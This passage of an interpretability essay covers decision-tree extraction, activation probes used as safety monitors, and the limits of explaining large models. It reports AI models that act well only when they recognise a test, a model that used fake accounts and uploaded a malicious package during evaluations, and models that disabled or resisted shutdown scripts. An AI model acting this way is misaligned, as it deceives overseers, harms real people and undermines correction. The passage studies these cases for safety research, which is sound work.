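TREPAN seems to do better, judging from the table and assuming each task has two possible answers. For heart disease, the network is wrong on 15.5% of examples, the tree is wrong on 18.2%, and they disagree on 5.9%, so the tree must repeat about 90% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives 83% for votes in Congress, 58% for protein-coding DNA and 40% for promoters. Some of the overlap probably comes from examples that would mislead any classifier, so even these figures may overstate how closely the trees reproduce the network's reasoning.

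Two models can also agree on the final answer but reach it differently. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, points out that very different scores can lead to the same decisions once a threshold turns them into yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that scores one loan applicant at 0.51 and another at 0.99 would accept both. A tree that also accepts both is faithful by the usual measure, but it doesn't show that a tiny change could have led the network to reject the first applicant.

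Rare behaviour is the hardest test for rule extraction. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a certain trigger appears, and the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000. TREPAN would give the node for those prompts a priority of at most 0.0001, so a tree limited to 15 questions would almost certainly not include one about the trigger. The tree could still agree with the model on up to 99.99% of prompts.

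## What has worked and what has failed on frontier models

People have turned some neural networks into readable rules, proofs or complete circuits, but those networks are tiny compared with frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Nobody has explained a frontier model in nearly as much detail. However, Google and Anthropic now use the internal activations of their frontier models for practical work, mostly for detection and sometimes for explanation.

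### Probes on live traffic

A company that offers a chatbot to the public wants to notice when someone asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A linear probe can monitor for such requests with far less compute than a second language model reading every conversation, because the probe reads activations that the chatbot has already computed. With 4,096 activations per token, the probe needs about 8,000 operations per token. A separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or 2 million times as many.

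*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports savings of about this size. Its probes were trained on artificial examples to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. They also worked on varied real conversations, and did about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job. In 2025 Anthropic similarly found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% as large as the monitored model.

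Probes are now part of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* builds on an earlier system that learned from artificial examples based on written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with weapons. In the version that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a linear probe checks each exchange first, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The average cost is

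cost of the first probe + (share passed on × cost of the second stage)

If the first probe sends 5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the second stage adds 20% to the compute needed to run the model, compute rises by about 1% on average.

The second stage combines two detectors because they seem to pick up different signals. If each misses 10% of harmful exchanges and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the combination is no better than either alone. The researchers tested the detectors on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, then ran the system in the background on real traffic.

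Google also uses probes in the public version of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing designs performed worse when moved from short texts to long ones. One general reason is that a long text offers more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly reacts to one token in 100,000, it will raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of texts with 100 tokens but on about 63% of texts with 100,000. Kramár and colleagues developed new designs that handle long texts.

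In these systems, labelled examples were enough to find a useful direction even though the encoding was distributed. No one had to trace a nonlinear step or name a new category. The engineers' main difficulty was making the probes work on inputs unlike the training examples, which is a problem for any classifier.

SAEs have had one notable success at this kind of work, despite their poor record against simple probes. The Japanese company Rakuten uses SAE probes to find personal information in text. According to Goodfire's *rakuten sae probes for pii detection*, they beat the alternatives when trained on synthetic data and applied to real data, when the text was not in English, and when some labels were wrong. The probes read the activations of a separate "sidecar" model. They scored 96%, while prompting the same model for a judgement scored 51%, so its activations contained information that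 its answers did not reliably reflect. However, Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that the SAE probes lost to other methods on English-only text.

### When the model recognises the test

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its usual tests and found a misconduct rate of 0%. The rate was this low because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

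Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness, then subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than this simple method.

The result is useful because it shows how the model might act when it does not treat the situation as a test. But the direction could also have contained something related to misconduct, in which case the push itself would have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but important to check. One could check by applying the same push in situations the model already treats as real, where it should have little effect.

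Distributed encoding was again the only barrier the researchers had to overcome, because "this is a test" is an ordinary idea. They did not find out how the model recognises tests. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.6, using natural language autoencoders to look for suspicions that did not appear in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with other methods.

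### What did the model think it was doing?

The same question came up in 2026, after a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led to real harm. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

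Four other incidents happened in evaluations that another partner built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

A model's attack on a real company is much worse if the model knew the company was real than if it believed the company was simulated, but the record of its actions may look the same in both cases. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating such incidents because the conclusions often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the situation drove its decision.

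AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but as of October they still disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either training had improved the models, or they had noticed that they were being tested. Their behaviour during a test would be the same in both cases, but it would differ outside one. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations as they did with Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested and seeing whether the good behaviour remains.

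### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatism

While these uses were growing, the two best-known company teams moved away from the goal of explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, that it would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and judge its work by measurable results. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

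The team named several obstacles to full reverse-engineering, which correspond to different barriers:

| Obstacle | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Superposition, especially across layers | Distributed encoding |
| Self-repair, which confuses experiments that disable parts | Redundancy (a form of distributed encoding) and nonlinear computation |
| SAE errors that show no sign of going away | Distributed encoding and size |
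| Sampled text, long conversations and the use of tools | Size and nonlinear computation |
| Readable designs that are too expensive for frontier models | Cost |

Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained. Some of a smaller SAE's error therefore comes from features that its dictionary was too small to include, not just from interference between known features.

The fourth obstacle has grown as models have become agents. An attribution graph explains one run of the network, but an agent that writes 20,000 tokens runs its network about 20,000 times. Each run depends on the tokens the agent has already chosen and on what its tools returned.

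The list doesn't include missing vocabulary, and the closest thing to it is the team's picture of a network. In this picture, some clear structure accounts for the main features of the network's behaviour, but a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" also matters for performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the tail. The heuristics might have no names, or there might just be a great many of them.

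The team also criticised itself for spending much of 2024 trying to lower the error of SAEs at a given sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be or what a lower error would make possible. Practical tests were more informative than measuring this error.

A case with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the team now prefers simple methods. The model was solving maths problems in a setup that would shut it down before it finished them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They explained and corrected the behaviour without looking at the model's activations. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models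 still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction.

One reader who commented on the post objected that people make important discoveries by following their curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, if methods have to beat easier ones that ignore a model's internals, those that score well will survive whether or not they produce understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports this, since the push worked without explaining how the model recognises tests. But a score can also measure understanding. The DeepMind team suggests testing an explanation by using it to predict, for example, the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving, and then trying that change.

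### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of the reasons explain why interpretability is needed rather than why it is hard. Anthropic has to investigate misconduct, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will change its models. Reading what models write may also become less useful for this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the method that explained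 Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown case will work less often.

One reason Lindsey gives is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Any of the barriers could explain this. By contrast, tools that turn internal activity into text have worked well enough that Anthropic uses them in monitors for its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

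Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the J-lens. The original weights every position in a text equally, although some positions give very noisy slopes. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, averages within each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It revealed the unstated middle steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, and it still needs only one table per layer.

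Neither team has shown that full explanation is impossible. DeepMind's team still regards it as one reasonable bet among several.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Some researchers argue that understanding a trained neural network might be impossible. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that a few lines of code can specify how to build and train a network, while the trained network may have no compact description. Hendrycks and Hiscott apply a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) to today's models, which may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to grasp.

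Almost no long string has a description much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description that saves more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

Trained weights aren't random strings, though. Anyone who had the training program, the data and the random starting values could in principle repeat the training exactly, so

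shortest description of the weights ≤ program + data + starting values

The program is short, and a short formula can generate the starting values, but the data can fill a large library. If a model has learned millions of unrelated facts and habits from its data, a complete description of it has to include them all.

But an incompressible system can be easy to understand. A phone book has no short description, because a person's name doesn't determine their number, but you can read each entry alone, as with the program that adds up a million payments. The argument from incompressibility is much stronger if the entries interact, as they do in nonlinear computation.

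People also rarely need a complete description, as the small circuits for verb agreement show. An explanation can leave out rarely used heuristics if they don't affect the behaviour in question. Omitting them is riskier when predicting behaviour on new inputs, because an obscure heuristic may matter on an unusual input.

*The limited upside of interpretability* takes the argument further for agents. An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, and the quickest way to predict it may be to run the agent in exactly those surroundings. If so, even perfect knowledge of its parts would offer no shortcut. The essay presents coarse descriptions, which leave out the details, as more promising. For example, people can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. "The model behaves better when it suspects a test" is also a coarse description, and it was useful for Sonnet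 4.5.

### Machines that read the parts

Another reply is that AI can do the reading. A person could need almost 800 hours to read the labels of all the neurons behind one token's prediction, but 10,000 copies of a language model reading at the same speed would finish in about five minutes. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, test those descriptions by experiment, and investigate models with hidden behaviors.

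This removes the problem of reading time, but people still receive only a summary. If the model has no short accurate description, the summary must leave things out, and people have to trust the reader to have left out the right things.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how such a reader can fail, although it involved transcripts rather than parts of a network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first used AI agents to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and then scanned about 141,000 of them. The agents had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator.

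Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. Even if the known incidents were no easier to find than unknown ones, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in twenty.

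Checking a sample of the reader's work has similar limits. If people check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong. In a network with a million parts, almost 10,000 labels could still be wrong, and a dangerous mechanism might involve only a few parts. A second AI reader would help only if it made different mistakes. Readers that write free text can also invent details, as natural language autoencoders do.

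How much people need to trust the reader depends on what it reports. If it reports that certain neurons make a model write insecure code, people can test this by switching those neurons off, without trusting the reader. But no single experiment can confirm a report that the model contains nothing dangerous. Researchers can estimate how much a reader misses by planting problems for it to find. In one such exercise, a team trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The DeepMind team admires this work but notes that the training data available to these researchers included some obviously suspicious documents, so some researchers could succeed with little more than a clever text search. A real problem might not leave such documents.

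### The record so far

The table lists what each method has achieved, including results from smaller models where those are the best evidence.

| Method | Barrier it reduced | Goal | Reported result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Distributed encoding | Detection | In use as monitors | Gemini, Claude |
| SAE probes | Distributed encoding | Detection | In use for personal data, but rarely better than linear probes elsewhere | Sidecar and open models |
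| Steering against test awareness | Distributed encoding | Prediction | Misconduct rose from 0% to about 8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attribution graphs | Distributed encoding, with some nonlinear steps held fixed | Explanation | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Natural language autoencoders | Missing vocabulary, in part | Explanation | Helped trace answers in the wrong language to faulty training data | Claude Opus 4.6 |
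| Neuron circuits | Distributed encoding and size | Explanation | About 200 neurons for verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training with few connections | Distributed encoding and size | Explanation and prediction | Predicted errors on long nested lists | Small research models |
| Mathematical analysis of weights | Nonlinear computation | Explanation and prediction | A formula for clock addition, and the failure rate of a 10-parameter network | Toy networks |
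| Extracted decision trees | Distributed encoding, by ignoring hidden units | Approximate explanation | Agreed with the network on 86–96% of new examples | Small classifiers |

Only four rows contain results from closed commercial models, and one of those models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not the largest Claude model when Anthropic studied it. The companies that own the models produced almost all of these results and chose which cases to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the weights. The only prediction about a closed model concerns one property, which researchers had already named. The only results that deal directly with nonlinear computation, instead of holding it fixed, come from toy networks.
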